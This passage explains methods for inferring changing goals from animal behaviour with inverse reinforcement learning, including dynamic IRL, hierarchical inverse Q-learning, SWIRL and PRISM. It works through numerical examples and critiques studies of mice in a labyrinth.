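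Sampling methods like Choi and Kim's become impractical when the reward is a deep neural network with many parameters, so Bighashdel and colleagues use a variant of EM. Their network has a shared part and a small separate part for each goal. The shared part turns the features of a state into a more useful description, and each goal's part turns that description into a reward. For each record, the E-step computes the probability of every existing goal and of one new goal. The faster of their two algorithms then picks a goal at random according to these probabilities. It adds a part to the network if it picked the new goal, and removes any goal left without records.

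They tested this on a 32-by-32 grid of randomly coloured cells. One goal gave a reward of 5 in cells with four neighbours of a certain colour, −10 in cells with five, and 0 elsewhere. The other goals used the same three rewards in a different order. No weighted sum of the individual colours can express these rules, and the network recovered the goals much better than either EM or Choi and Kim's method. Versions that fixed the number of goals at two or five did worse when the true number was different.

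### How the fit can go wrong

The result of EM depends heavily on its starting values. If two goals begin with identical rewards, the E-step splits every record between them in the same proportions, the M-step refits them identically, and they never separate. Random starting values prevent this, but EM can still settle on a *local optimum*, a solution that no small change improves even though a better one exists.

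A local optimum can be hard to recognise from the likelihood. In *LiMIIRL*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) simulated travellers who each preferred one of three kinds of terrain, and fitted 100 records in each of 100 random grids. They compared random starting values with a *warm start*, which first groups the records by the terrain they cross and fits a reward to each group. On records not used for fitting, the average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 20.05 with random starts and 19.65 with the warm start, a difference well within the margin of error. But the reward lost by acting on the inferred goals was 6.75 with random starts and 3.70 with the warm start, close to the 3.65 they got with the true labels.

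This is a serious problem for work on animals, because researchers don't know the true rewards and can only compare likelihoods. Two fits may predict new behaviour about equally well but imply different goals. A warm start helps if different goals lead to visibly different paths. In the Porto taxi routes that Snoswell and colleagues fitted, the groups overlapped, and one of their two versions saved no time.

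The numbering of the goals is also arbitrary. Michini and How (2012) note in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that swapping the labels leaves the probability of a grouping unchanged. Five goals can therefore be numbered in 120 equally good ways. If goal 1 is "water" in one run and "home" in the next, averaging the two reward maps for goal 1 produces a map that matches neither goal. Researchers have to match up the goals before they can compare runs, and Snoswell and colleagues do this by finding the pairing with the smallest total error.

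Duplicate goals, like the three in the puddle experiment, arise because splitting one goal into two identical ones, each with half the share, leaves the likelihood unchanged. Extra goals can even help with fitting. On Choi and Kim's highway, allowing EM six goals instead of three cut its loss from 4.53 to 0.89, probably because more starting points made one more likely to land near each driver's true goal. The number of fitted goals is therefore a poor guide to how many an animal has.

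### An animal that changes its mind

All clustering methods that work on whole records assume that the goal stays the same throughout each record. Zhu and colleagues point out that these methods cannot represent a goal that changes partway through.

Suppose a mouse passes the fork ten times while looking for water and goes left nine times, then passes it ten more times while heading home and goes left twice. With the original "water" and "home" policies and equal shares, the mixture model gives the whole record a 90% probability of being "home". The M-step then counts each water-seeking turn, with a weight of 0.9, as evidence of how a mouse goes home. The record's log-likelihood is −20.3, compared with −8.3 for an observer who knew when the goal changed. If K allows a third goal, EM can improve the fit by adding one whose policy is to go left 55% of the time, although the mouse never had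 such a goal.

The 500-step records from the labyrinth can easily include a drink, a long stretch of exploring and a trip home. Cutting records into shorter pieces would make a change of goal within a piece less likely, but shorter pieces also contain less evidence about the goal, and three turns were only enough for 0.72.

Michini and How go to the other extreme and cluster single decisions. Each of their goals is a *subgoal*, a reward at only one place, and the restaurant rule determines how many there are. They tested the method on a simulated agent that visited three places in turn and returned to its starting point. Their method found all four subgoals, while three methods that assume a single reward never settled on a good policy for this loop. But their method ignores the order of the decisions, so two consecutive steps are no more likely to share a goal than two steps an hour apart.

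## How does a model find a change of goal within one record?

A model can locate a change of goal only if it uses the order of an animal's decisions. A mouse that was heading for water a second ago is probably still heading for water, so neighbouring steps should usually share a goal. Researchers have built this expectation into IRL in two ways. Some models let several goals act at once, with strengths that drift slowly, while others let only one goal act at a time but allow abrupt changes between goals.

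### Goals that fade in and out

Ashwood and colleagues chose gradual change. In their method, *dynamic IRL*, the reward for being in state s at step t is

rₜ(s) = Σ wₖ(t) uₖ(s), summing over the K goals

Here uₖ is goal k's map, which assigns a fixed reward to every state, and wₖ(t) is that map's weight at step t. Suppose the water map assigns a reward of 1 to the spout and the home map assigns 1 to the exit. A mouse with weights of 3 for water and 1 for home wants both but wants water more. If the weights later change to 1 and 3, it mostly wants to go home.

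Splitting the reward into two maps and their weights takes only 354 numbers, while a separate reward for each of the maze's 127 nodes at each of 50 steps would take 6,350.

The weights follow a *random walk*, which means that each one equals its previous value plus a small random change:

wₖ(t) = wₖ(t − 1) + ε, where ε has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

Ashwood and colleagues reason that thirst, hunger and fatigue change slowly compared with the time between decisions. During fitting, the random walk penalizes each change in a weight by the square of the change divided by 2σ². With σ = 0.25, raising a weight by 2 in one step incurs a penalty of 32 units of log-likelihood, while raising it by 0.25 on each of eight steps incurs a total penalty of only 4. The model can still represent a jump, but only if the actions provide strong evidence for one.

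To predict the action at step t, the computer solves the soft Bellman equation using the rewards for that step. A 50-step record therefore requires solving the equation 50 times, which Sheng and colleagues consider a drawback of the method. The fitting starts from random maps and weights, then alternates between improving the maps with the weights fixed and improving the weights with the maps fixed. A penalty keeps the rewards in the maps from growing too large. The procedure resembles EM, but it has no hidden labels to infer because every goal is active all the time.

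Ashwood and colleagues first tested this on a simulated traveller in a five-by-five grid. Over 50 steps, the traveller's desire for water faded while its desire to go home grew. From 160 records, the method accurately recovered both maps and both sets of weights. Before comparing these with the true ones, the researchers had to settle arbitrary choices such as scale, because doubling a map and halving its weights leaves the reward unchanged.

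### What dynamic IRL found in the labyrinth

For the mice, each record was one visit to the maze, with one step per second. Ashwood and colleagues grouped visits that followed similar paths and kept only 200 from the thirsty mice and 207 from the mice that had water in their cage. This selection also removed roughly the first 25 visits of each animal, when it was still learning the maze.

The thirsty mice had a water map, with a large reward at the port, and a home map, with a large reward at the exit. The weight on the water map was high when a mouse entered and then gradually fell, while the weight on the home map rose. After about six seconds, home became more rewarding than water. The rest of the maze had only a small reward throughout.

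The other mice also had a home map whose weight rose during the visit. Their second map gave some reward to many places in the maze, a very low reward to the exit and a very high one to a node not far inside. Ashwood and colleagues call this an "explore" map, because a mouse that puts a positive weight on it will leave home for the maze. The reward at the water port was almost the same as the average elsewhere, as expected, since these mice got no water there.

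These maps describe a narrow sample of what the mice did. Ashwood and colleagues fitted about 4,000 decisions at a time, or about 20 per visit. In the original analysis by Rosenberg and colleagues, the thirsty mice spent 84% of their maze time exploring, yet dynamic IRL found no exploration goal for them. This is probably because the selected visits were mostly short trips to the water and back. Ashwood and colleagues also made all the visits the same length by cutting long ones and padding short ones with time at the exit. They report little padding, but it would still have added to the late rise in the home weight.

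Another limitation is that all the visits share one schedule of weights. If water has a weight of 2 at the sixth second, it has that weight for every mouse on every visit. Suppose ten mice each lose interest in water abruptly, one at step 4, the next at step 5, and so on up to step 13. The proportion of mice that still want water falls steadily, so the shared weight that best fits them also falls gradually. A smooth curve from dynamic IRL is therefore poor evidence that any one animal's desires change smoothly.

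### One goal at a time

The alternative is a switching model, in which each step of a record has its own hidden goal. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, let the goal change within a record and learned how likely each change was in every state, including states the agent never visited. Zhu and colleagues later applied the idea to animals with *hierarchical inverse Q-learning*, as did Jha, Geadah and Pillow with *discrete dynamic IRL*, in *Modeling Complex Animal Behavior with Latent State Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Jha and Pillow had also worked on the original dynamic IRL, and they moved to modelling sudden changes partly because the rewards they had inferred with that method seemed to switch abruptly, even though it favours slow drift.

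Both methods assume that the hidden goals form a *Markov chain*, in which the probability of each goal at the next step depends only on the current goal. The chain's parameters are ρₖ, the probability that a record starts with goal k, and Λⱼₖ, the probability of moving from goal j to goal k at each step. If a goal has a 0.9 chance of continuing at each step, it lasts ten steps on average. At each step, the animal draws its action from the softmax policy for its current goal.

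Fitting such a model requires the probability of each goal at each step, given all the actions in the record. Calculating this directly would mean adding up the probabilities of every possible sequence of goals, and two goals over 500 steps give more than 10¹⁵⁰ sequences. The *forward-backward algorithm* gets the exact answer without listing them, because in a Markov chain the next goal depends on past goals only through the current one.

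### Six turns, forwards and backwards

The forward pass goes through the record from the start and keeps one number for each goal:

f₁(k) = ρₖ πₖ(a₁ | s₁)

fₜ(k) = πₖ(aₜ | sₜ) Σ fₜ₋₁(j) Λⱼₖ, summing over the previous goals j

The number fₜ(k) is the probability of seeing all the actions up to step t and having goal k at that step. Dividing it by its sum over all goals gives the running probability of goal k.

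Suppose again that a mouse goes left with probability 0.9 under a "water" policy and 0.2 under a "home" policy, and otherwise goes right. Both goals are equally likely at the start, and the mouse has a 0.9 chance of keeping its goal from one turn to the next. Its record is left, left, left, right, right, right.

After the first turn, "water" has a weight of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and "home" has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so the probability of "water" is 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. Before the second turn, the observer allows for a possible switch, which lowers this probability to 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1, or 0.75. Another left turn then raises it to 0.93. Repeating these two steps gives the running probabilities in the table.

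| Turn | Probability of "water", from the turns so far | Probability of "water", from the whole record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. left | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 2. left | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 3. left | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| 4. right | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 5. right | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 6. right | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The first right turn leaves the running probability close to one half, since a thirsty mouse sometimes turns right by chance. The next two right turns make this explanation much less likely, but the forward pass cannot use them to revise its verdict on the fourth turn. The backward pass supplies this missing evidence. It starts from the end of the record with bₜ(k) = 1 and works towards the beginning:

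bₜ(k) = Σ Λₖⱼ πⱼ(aₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁) bₜ₊₁(j), summing over the next goals j

This is the probability of all the later actions if the mouse has goal k at step t. The probability of goal k given the whole record is then

P(goal k at step t | record) = fₜ(k) bₜ(k) / Σ fₜ(j) bₜ(j), summing over all goals j

Using the later turns lowers the probability of "water" at the fourth turn from 0.45 to 0.10. The probability at the third turn also falls, from 0.96 to 0.76, because the mouse might already have decided to go home and turned left anyway. The same quantities give a 0.66 chance that the mouse switched from "water" to "home" between the third and fourth turns, a 0.15 chance that it switched one turn earlier and a 0.08 chance that it switched one turn later.

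One unusual turn matters less when goals are more persistent. With a 0.99 chance of keeping the goal, the running probability of "water" after the first right turn would still be 0.84. With a 0.5 chance, earlier turns would carry no information about the current goal, and the right turn alone would lower the probability to 0.11.

Allowing a switch makes this record about eight times as likely. Its likelihood is 0.0196 in the switching model and 0.0024 in a mixture model with the same two policies, where one goal must explain all six turns.

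### Updating the goals

The forward and backward passes make up the E-step of EM. The M-step again solves an ordinary IRL problem to find each goal's reward function, but the weights now apply to single steps instead of whole records. The third left turn, for example, counts as 0.76 of a turn for "water" and 0.24 for "home". Zhu and colleagues apply the weights by random sampling, so a step with a 0.76 probability of belonging to a goal has a 0.76 chance of entering that goal's data set. They then run inverse action-value iteration or inverse Q-learning on each set.

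The M-step also updates the chances of switching. The new chance of leaving "water" is the expected number of switches away from it divided by the expected number of steps spent in it, not counting the last step of the record. In the six-turn record this is 0.93/2.70, or 34%, far above the starting value of 10%. With a short record, EM can therefore estimate that goals last only a few steps.

Jha and colleagues guard against this with a "sticky" prior, which adds imaginary steps on which the animal kept its goal. Ten such steps would reduce the 34% to about 7%. They tried settings from 1 to 1,000 and chose between them by how well the model predicted held-out data. They also favour maps in which neighbouring nodes have similar rewards. Both preferences are reasonable, but they make the results look tidier, since the long stretches with one goal and the broad rewarding regions come partly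 from these preferences.

### Thirsty, tired and exploring

Zhu and colleagues fitted hierarchical inverse Q-learning to the same selected visits that Ashwood and colleagues had used. For the thirsty mice, they describe two goals, "thirsty" and "tired". Under "thirsty", the mouse takes the shortest route to the water port. Under "tired", it goes from the port to the exit and stays there. "Thirsty" is the more probable goal at the start of a visit, but "tired" gradually becomes the more probable one. Both goals tend to persist, but a switch from "thirsty" to "tired" is more likely than the reverse, so a mouse that has started for the exit seldom turns back to drink.

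These results are close to those of dynamic IRL, although a goal labelled "home" in one method is labelled "tired" in the other. The mice's paths show that they went to the exit and stayed there, but not whether they were tired, hungry or looking for somewhere to sleep.

The mice with water in their cage had an "exploring" goal, which keeps them in the maze, and a "tired" goal, which takes them back to the exit. At each step, a mouse with the "exploring" goal was more likely to switch to "tired" than to keep exploring. In a Markov chain, such a goal lasts less than two steps on average, or less than two seconds here. That is hard to reconcile with Rosenberg and colleagues' finding that these mice spent 95% of their maze time exploring. The selection of similar visits may again explain the mismatch, or the "exploring" goal may mainly describe how mice leave the entrance.

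### Ten mice, fitted separately

Jha and colleagues avoided the selection problem by using nearly the whole night. They fitted the model to each of the ten thirsty mice separately, leaving out the first 20 minutes, when the animals were still learning the maze. This left 6,600 to 19,000 steps per mouse, about 15,000 on average, which is far more data on each animal than dynamic IRL used for the whole group.

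Jha and colleagues settled on three maps per mouse. One was a water-seeking map in all ten animals, although the researchers had not given the model the water's location. The mice spent about 30–40% of their time pursuing this goal. Jha and colleagues interpret the other two maps as exploration. They do not describe a separate home map, whereas both methods fitted to selected visits by the same mice found one as well as a water map. The goals a model finds depend heavily on what the observer includes in the records.

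The mice fell into two groups of five based on their two exploration maps. Mice in one group used all three maps about equally. For one of these mice, reward was highest in two opposite corners of the maze on one exploration map and along the top edge on the other. Each of this mouse's goals had a 93–95% chance of continuing from one second to the next, so it lasted 14 to 20 seconds on average.

The other five mice relied on the water map and one main exploration map, and used the third map only occasionally. In some of these mice, the third map was most rewarding at junctions, and Jha and colleagues suggest that it captures moments when the mouse is deciding where to go next. But it would be strange for a mouse to want to reach a corner or a junction for its own sake. Rosenberg and colleagues showed with a simulated walker that turning habits alone can make a mouse visit some parts of the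 maze much more often than others.

Ten mice are too few to tell whether the two groups are distinct types or parts of a continuous range.

Rosenberg and colleagues had found that their mice differed little from one another. The mice divided their time between drinking, leaving and exploring in similar proportions, and the dead ends they visited most were nearly the same. Repeating the fit from other starting values might also move a mouse from one group to the other.

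The time spent seeking water also depends on the definition. Under Rosenberg and colleagues' rules, thirsty mice spent only 16% of their time in the maze on drinking and leaving combined, about half of what the model assigns to water-seeking alone. Neither figure measures thirst directly. The rules count only direct paths to the port, so a mouse that takes one wrong turn on its way to drink is classed as exploring until that turn, whereas the model can treat the whole detour as a search for water.

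### Was the test of sudden change a fair one?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that abrupt switching describes natural behaviour better than smooth change. Part of their evidence comes from the simulated traveller, which always set out for the far corner but sometimes gave up and went back to its starting corner. It had a 30% chance of switching goals each time it ran into a barrier, and a 50% chance of giving up if it was still travelling at the eighth step. The researchers generated 1,024 records and fitted both methods with one goal and with two.

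With two goals, hierarchical inverse Q-learning predicted new moves almost as well as the traveller's true policies did, and the average probability it assigned to the traveller having given up matched the truth at every step. Adding a second goal improved dynamic IRL only slightly. Early on, it overestimated the probability of giving up, and after the eighth step it underestimated it. Its best version recovered the policy for reaching the far corner more accurately than hierarchical inverse Q-learning did, but recovered the policy for giving up poorly.

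The test put dynamic IRL at a disadvantage because the simulated traveller switched suddenly. Zhu and colleagues tried to compensate by varying σ from 0.01 to 10 to let the method's weights change more abruptly. This made little difference, which they take to mean that dynamic IRL has trouble with sudden changes. But even with a larger σ, dynamic IRL has to change its weights at the same step in every record, although the travellers hit barriers at different times. This shared schedule may have hurt its performance more than smoothness did.

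The two methods also differ in ways unrelated to switching. Hierarchical inverse Q-learning outperformed dynamic IRL even when each method had only one goal, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to its solver, inverse action-value iteration. Hierarchical inverse Q-learning also assigns a reward to every action in every state, for a total of 125 in this grid, while dynamic IRL assigns one to each state, for a total of 25. The extra rewards let it match almost any pattern of moves.

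The test put the switching model at a disadvantage too, because the traveller's chance of switching goals depended on barriers and on the clock, which a Markov chain over goals ignores. The model still did well, which suggests that it can tolerate some error in its assumptions about when goals change.

Ashwood and colleagues had made the opposite choice in their own simulation, where the weights drifted slowly and at the same time in every record. So each method has done well on data that suit it. A fairer experiment would simulate both kinds of change, vary the timing between records, and give both models the same solver and the same form of reward.

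The data from real mice also do not show whether goals change suddenly or gradually. Hierarchical inverse Q-learning predicted behaviour on the labyrinth visits better than dynamic IRL, but the same differences between the methods could explain some of the improvement. When Zhu and colleagues averaged the probability of "thirsty" over all 200 visits, it fell gradually, like the weight on the water map. Sudden switches at different times and a slow decline in every mouse would both produce such a curve.

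A single record contains too little evidence to tell whether a goal changed suddenly or gradually. If the mouse's chance of going left at the fork fell in equal steps from 0.9 on the first turn to 0.2 on the sixth, the record left, left, left, right, right, right would have a probability of 0.12. If the chance instead dropped from 0.9 to 0.2 after the third turn, the probability would be 0.37. Even this record, which looks like a perfect switch, is only about three times as likely under a sudden change as under a gradual one.

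Zhu and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment, led by Ashwood, in which mice making simple perceptual choices alternated between distinct strategies. This supports the general idea that animals change suddenly, but a strategy for a two-choice task is not the same as a desire for water or rest.

*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2025) provides newer support for smooth change. They describe behaviour as a blend of reusable patterns, or motifs, whose weights follow a random walk like the one in dynamic IRL. A mouse grooming its side, for example, might combine a grooming motif with a turning motif. In recordings of freely moving mice, their model distinguished real movements from mismatched ones better than three alternatives, including a widely used model that gives each moment a single label.

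Wang and colleagues did not infer rewards from those recordings, which track eight points on the body 30 times a second. Body movements could blend smoothly even if the goal behind them changes all at once. For the labyrinth, Wang and colleagues first divided the paths into water-seeking, home-seeking and exploration, then inferred a separate reward function for each. Most motifs there belonged mainly to one of the three. Because this analysis starts from separate goals, it cannot show that the goals blend.

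### Planning as if the goal will last

Dynamic IRL and the two switching models let the goal change during a record, but they calculate the value of each action as if the current reward function will apply forever. This is a questionable assumption about how animals plan. Jha and colleagues state it openly, describing the value of a location under a goal as the future reward the animal would collect if it kept that goal.

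In a switching model, an animal that anticipated its own changes of goal would instead value an action by

Qₖ(s, a) = rₖ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Σ Λₖⱼ Vⱼ(s′), summing over next states s′ and next goals j

The last part averages the value of the next state over the goals the animal might have by then. The existing methods use only Vₖ(s′), the value under the current goal.

The difference can be large if goals are short-lived. In one of the mice that Jha and colleagues describe, the water-seeking goal had a 7% chance of ending each second, and so about a one in three chance of ending during a six-second trip to the port. If a maze had two equally distant water ports, a mouse that expected to go home after drinking might prefer the one nearer the exit because it would shorten the whole journey. A model that plans only for water could fit this preference only by assigning a larger reward to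 the water there.

Jha and colleagues consider their assumption biologically plausible, since an animal presumably plans according to what it wants now. Ashwood and colleagues thought about letting the mouse foresee its future rewards, but were unsure whether mice can. The simpler assumption also makes fitting much easier, because the M-step splits into a separate IRL problem for each goal. It would not split this way if the value of seeking water depended on the value of going home.

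## What if a change of goal depends on the past?

After a mouse drinks from the water port in the labyrinth, the port gives no more water for 90 seconds, so the mouse has a good reason to leave. Rosenberg and colleagues note that the mice generally did leave during this wait, although nothing forced them to. A Markov chain over goals cannot represent this reason, because it gives the mouse the same chance of losing interest in water one step before reaching the port as one step after drinking.

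A chain also gets the return to the port wrong. If an exploring mouse has a fixed chance of becoming thirsty at each step, it is most likely to become thirsty on the first step after it starts exploring. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) describes a simulated maze agent with a more sensible, hand-written rule. After each reward, the agent must explore for seven steps. At every step after that, it has a fixed chance of heading for the reward again, and once it sets off, it keeps going until it arrives. To infer such a rule, an observer must consider how long ago the last reward was, which neither the current goal nor location reveals.

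### Goals that change in certain places

The simplest remedy is to let the chance of a change of goal depend on where the animal is, as Nguyen and colleagues did in locally consistent IRL. Their method replaces the chain's single probability Λⱼₖ of moving from goal j to goal k with a separate probability Λⱼₖ(s) for each state s.

Suppose a mouse with the "water" goal has a 5% chance of dropping that goal at each node on the way to the port and an 80% chance at the port itself. The probability that the goal lasts for the six steps from the entrance and ends at the port is then 0.95⁶ × 0.8, or 59%. If the chance of dropping the goal were the same at every node, this probability would be at most 5.7%, reached when that chance is one in seven.

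Nguyen and colleagues can also calculate the chance of a change of goal from features of each place, which lets them predict changes where they have no data. They simulated a traveller that sometimes gave up at barriers, then removed every record that passed through one barrier. The method still closely estimated the chance of giving up at that barrier.

They also fitted two goals to the routes of 59 Singapore taxis with the same start and destination, and let the chance of changing goal depend on speed. Drivers on a detour along certain roads tended to stick with it when moving slowly and switch to the direct route when moving fast. Speed may not be the cause, since it also depends on which road a taxi is on.

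### Rewards that depend on the last few places

Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, let the reward depend on the past as well. Their model, SWIRL (short for "switching IRL"), has two main parts:

P(zₜ₊₁ = k | zₜ = j, sₜ) = Λⱼₖ(sₜ)

reward at step t under goal k = rₖ(hₜ, aₜ), where hₜ is the last L states, ending with sₜ

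Here zₜ is the hidden goal at step t. In the first formula, the change of goal depends on location. In the second, L is the length of history the researcher allows. Each goal has a softmax policy πₖ(aₜ | hₜ), which also depends on the last L states.

This could matter at the port. With L = 1, a mouse earns the same reward for every step it spends there. Ke and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.95, so a reward of 1 per step would be worth 20 to a mouse that stayed forever, and a mouse that kept this goal should never leave. With L = 2, the reward can depend on whether the mouse has just arrived or was already there.

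Several older models make the same assumptions as restricted versions of SWIRL.

| Model | What the chance of a new goal depends on | What the reward depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy IRL | There is only one goal | Current state |
| Hierarchical inverse Q-learning | Current goal | Current state |
| Locally consistent IRL | Current goal and state | Current state |
| SWIRL with L = 2 | Current goal and state | Current and previous states |

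The reward can also depend on the action, except in locally consistent IRL. SWIRL and the older model solve for the rewards in different ways, so a restricted SWIRL may not give exactly the same results. Ke and colleagues also show a connection between SWIRL and the autoregressive hidden Markov model, which neuroscientists use to divide behaviour into segments. The autoregressive model is like a SWIRL model that learns each segment's policy directly, without inferring a reward.

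SWIRL is fitted with EM and the forward-backward algorithm, much like the simpler switching models. The main extra computation comes from treating each sequence of L states as one enlarged state. The labyrinth's 127 nodes become 127², or 16,129, pairs when L is 2, and about two million triples when L is 3.

Sheng and colleagues argue that this growth limits L to small values in practice. But most of the pairs cannot occur, because a mouse can only reach a node from a neighbouring one. Rosenberg and colleagues count at most 3 × 127, or 381, two-node histories. Ke and colleagues fitted a model with L = 4 in two to three hours. Lack of data may limit L more than computing time does. When Rosenberg and colleagues predicted a mouse's turns from a fixed number of recent nodes, using more than two led to overfitting.

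Even a history of four nodes covers only a small part of the 90-second wait. Rosenberg and colleagues report that a mouse in the maze makes about 2,000 navigation decisions an hour, or about 50 in 90 seconds. SWIRL therefore has to use the mouse's location as a clue to how much time has passed. Ke and colleagues reason that a mouse near the port has probably just drunk, while one far away may have had time to get thirsty again. But some runs from the entrance to the port took only two seconds, so distance is weak evidence that 90 seconds have passed.

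### What SWIRL found

Ke and colleagues first simulated a traveller on a five-by-five grid with a home and a water port. The water goal rewarded the traveller for arriving at the port and for leaving it, but not for staying. The traveller was more likely to switch to the home goal after visiting the port, and to the water goal after returning home. They generated 200 records of 500 steps each, fitted the models to 80% of the records and tested them on the rest.

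All four versions of SWIRL, with and without each kind of history, predicted the test records better than a single-goal model. Only the two versions in which goal changes depended on location reliably identified the active goal, and only the full model, which also had L = 2, recovered the rewards accurately. The full model still gave reasonable results when the researchers scrambled up to 30% of the states and actions in the training data.

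This is a good check that the fitting works, but it is not evidence about mice, because the traveller followed the same rules that the full model assumes.

For the labyrinth, Ke and colleagues divided the thirsty mice's paths into 238 records of 500 steps, far longer than the selected visits Ashwood and colleagues used. Both kinds of history improved predictions on held-out records. With three goals, the full model found a water map with a high reward at the port, a home map with a high reward at the central junction (which leads to the exit), and an explore map that rewarded most other parts of the maze. The researchers had not given the model the location of the port or the exit.

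The water map gave a high reward for reaching the port from anywhere. On the explore map, where rewards ran from 0 to 1, a mouse at the port got 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying. Ke and colleagues point out that the higher reward for leaving makes sense given the 90-second wait.

But the port is also a dead end, and a mouse at any dead end has to turn around to leave. If the reward for leaving exceeds the reward for staying by the same amount at the other 63 dead ends, the difference has little to do with water. The explore map also gave a reward of 0.7 for reaching the port from elsewhere, so the model had not cleanly separated exploring from seeking water.

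The full model divided the records into easily interpreted stretches. "Water" stretches consistently ended around a visit to the port, and "home" stretches typically ended at or near the central junction. The simpler versions often switched rapidly between labels, and labelled some stretches "water" although the mouse never reached the port. Ke and colleagues conclude that mice are unlikely to change their minds quickly and that they consider at least two locations when choosing where to go.

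Turning habits could explain part of this result, because mice prefer to keep going forwards through a junction. With L = 1, the model has no direct way to represent the direction of travel, so it may have to change goals whenever a mouse passes the same junction in a different direction. With L = 2, the reward can represent the habit. That would produce longer stretches between goal changes and better predictions, but part of the inferred reward would then reflect turning habits rather than goals.

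Models with L = 3 and L = 4 predicted the mice even better and divided the records in nearly the same way. Ke and colleagues suggest that mice rely on a longer history because they may not know the whole maze. Longer histories would also capture more complicated turning habits.

Letting the reward depend on past states does not always improve predictions. In recordings of mice in an empty arena, including the previous state made predictions worse. Ke and colleagues attribute this to their data preparation, which merged repeated behaviours and so left uneven time gaps between steps.

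### A network that picks the goal

Sheng and colleagues avoid choosing L by using a recurrent neural network in their Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model, or PRISM. The network processes a record one step at a time and keeps a running summary of it as a list of 128 numbers. At each step, it converts this summary into a probability for each goal. In principle, it could learn to count barriers or track the time since the last drink.

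If gₜ(k) is the network's probability for goal k at step t, the posterior probability of that goal is

P(goal k at step t | record) = gₜ(k) πₖ(aₜ | sₜ) / Σ gₜ(j) πⱼ(aₜ | sₜ), summing over all goals j

Suppose the network gives "water" a probability of 0.6 and "home" 0.4, and the mouse turns right at the fork. With the earlier policies, a right turn has a probability of 0.1 under "water" and 0.8 under "home". The posterior probability of "water" is therefore 0.06/(0.06 + 0.32), or about 0.16.

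This formula needs no forward or backward pass, because PRISM treats the goals at different steps as independent once the record is known. But this means later actions can't correct the estimate of the goal at an earlier step. In the six-turn record, the last two turns helped to lower the probability of "water" at the fourth turn from 0.45 to 0.10. PRISM's recurrent network can't use later turns in this way.

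The fit splits into separate problems for the same reason as in other EM methods. The M-step maximises

Σ wₜₖ [log gₜ(k) + log πₖ(aₜ | sₜ)], summing over the steps t and the goals k

The weights wₜₖ are the posterior probabilities, which the M-step holds fixed. Only the first logarithm depends on the network, and only the second depends on the rewards. Each policy πₖ depends on just one reward function, so the second part splits again into K ordinary IRL problems. PRISM solves each one with inverse action-value iteration, weighting each step by wₜₖ.

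Nothing in this sum stops the network from changing its mind at every step, so Sheng and colleagues can add two penalties when they train it:

λ₁ Σ wₜₖ |gₜ(k) − gₜ₋₁(k)| + λ₂ Σ D(gₜ₋₁ ‖ gₜ)

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties. D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If there are two goals and the probability of "water" falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the first sum is 0.8 whether the fall takes one step or eight equal steps. The second sum is 1.76 for the sudden fall and 0.22 for the gradual one, so the second penalty favours gradual change.

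Sheng and colleagues set the penalties to λ₁ = 2.22 and λ₂ = 1.48 for the labyrinth and to zero in their other experiments. With three goals, PRISM found water, home and explore maps similar to SWIRL's. The penalties partly produce the long stretches spent on one goal, as the "sticky" prior does in Jha and colleagues' model.

### A traveller that gets frustrated

To test whether PRISM can detect a change of goal that depends on the past, Sheng and colleagues simulated a traveller with a hidden frustration counter. The traveller sets out for the far corner of a five-by-five grid and may give up and head back to its starting corner. The counter starts at zero and rises by one each time the traveller meets a barrier. The chance of switching goals is 15% times the count, up to 90%, and the counter returns to zero after a switch. Two travellers with the same goal in the same square can therefore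 have very different chances of giving up.

The researchers generated 1,024 records and compared PRISM with hierarchical inverse Q-learning and three single-goal methods. PRISM predicted held-out moves best, and hierarchical inverse Q-learning was a close second. They also measured the error in each method's inferred long-run values.

| Method | Goals | Value error, reaching the corner | Value error, giving up |
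|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 2 | 2.40 ± 0.37 | 5.60 ± 0.45 |
| Hierarchical inverse Q-learning | 2 | 2.51 ± 0.13 | 6.12 ± 0.38 |
| Inverse action-value iteration | 1 | 2.06 ± 0.02 | 6.74 ± 0.00 |
| Maximum causal entropy IRL | 1 | 5.32 ± 0.00 | 6.67 ± 0.00 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 1 | 6.61 ± 0.00 | 6.76 ± 0.00 |

Sheng and colleagues write that PRISM had the lowest error for both goals, but in their results inverse action-value iteration, which used only one goal, had a lower error for reaching the corner. PRISM was the best at recovering the goal of giving up, though its error was only 17% lower than that of inverse action-value iteration, which had no separate reward function for giving up. PRISM's error was also 0.52 lower than that of hierarchical inverse Q-learning, a difference only slightly larger than the variation between test runs. Modelling the switches better improved the inferred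 rewards only modestly.

The comparison also left out SWIRL, the most relevant alternative. If the barriers stay in the same squares, as in the similar test by Nguyen and colleagues, a model in which goal changes depend on location could learn where the traveller tends to give up. It would still not capture the counter, but it might predict the moves nearly as well.

In one example record, PRISM's probability of giving up rose with the counter and jumped after repeated barriers. Sheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the network tracks frustration, but the network might only have responded to the traveller turning back. A more convincing test would check whether it can predict the switch before the traveller changes direction.

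### How much the network explains by itself

PRISM's network has about 50,000 adjustable numbers. The three reward functions for the labyrinth have a total of 1,524, one for each combination of 127 nodes, four actions and three goals. The network is so flexible in how it selects the goal that it can account for patterns the rewards do not explain.

Extra goals help predict the next action only if their probabilities vary with the record. If "water" and "home" are always equally likely at the fork, the mouse goes left 55% of the time, and a single reward function can produce the same policy. Any improvement over a single-goal model must therefore come from the part of the model that picks the goal. In a plain Markov chain with three goals, that part has only eight free parameters.

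One of Sheng and colleagues' tests illustrates this. They replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, another type of neural network, and kept three goals. The score on held-out labyrinth records fell to almost exactly that of the one-goal model, probably because the transformer failed to learn when each goal was active.

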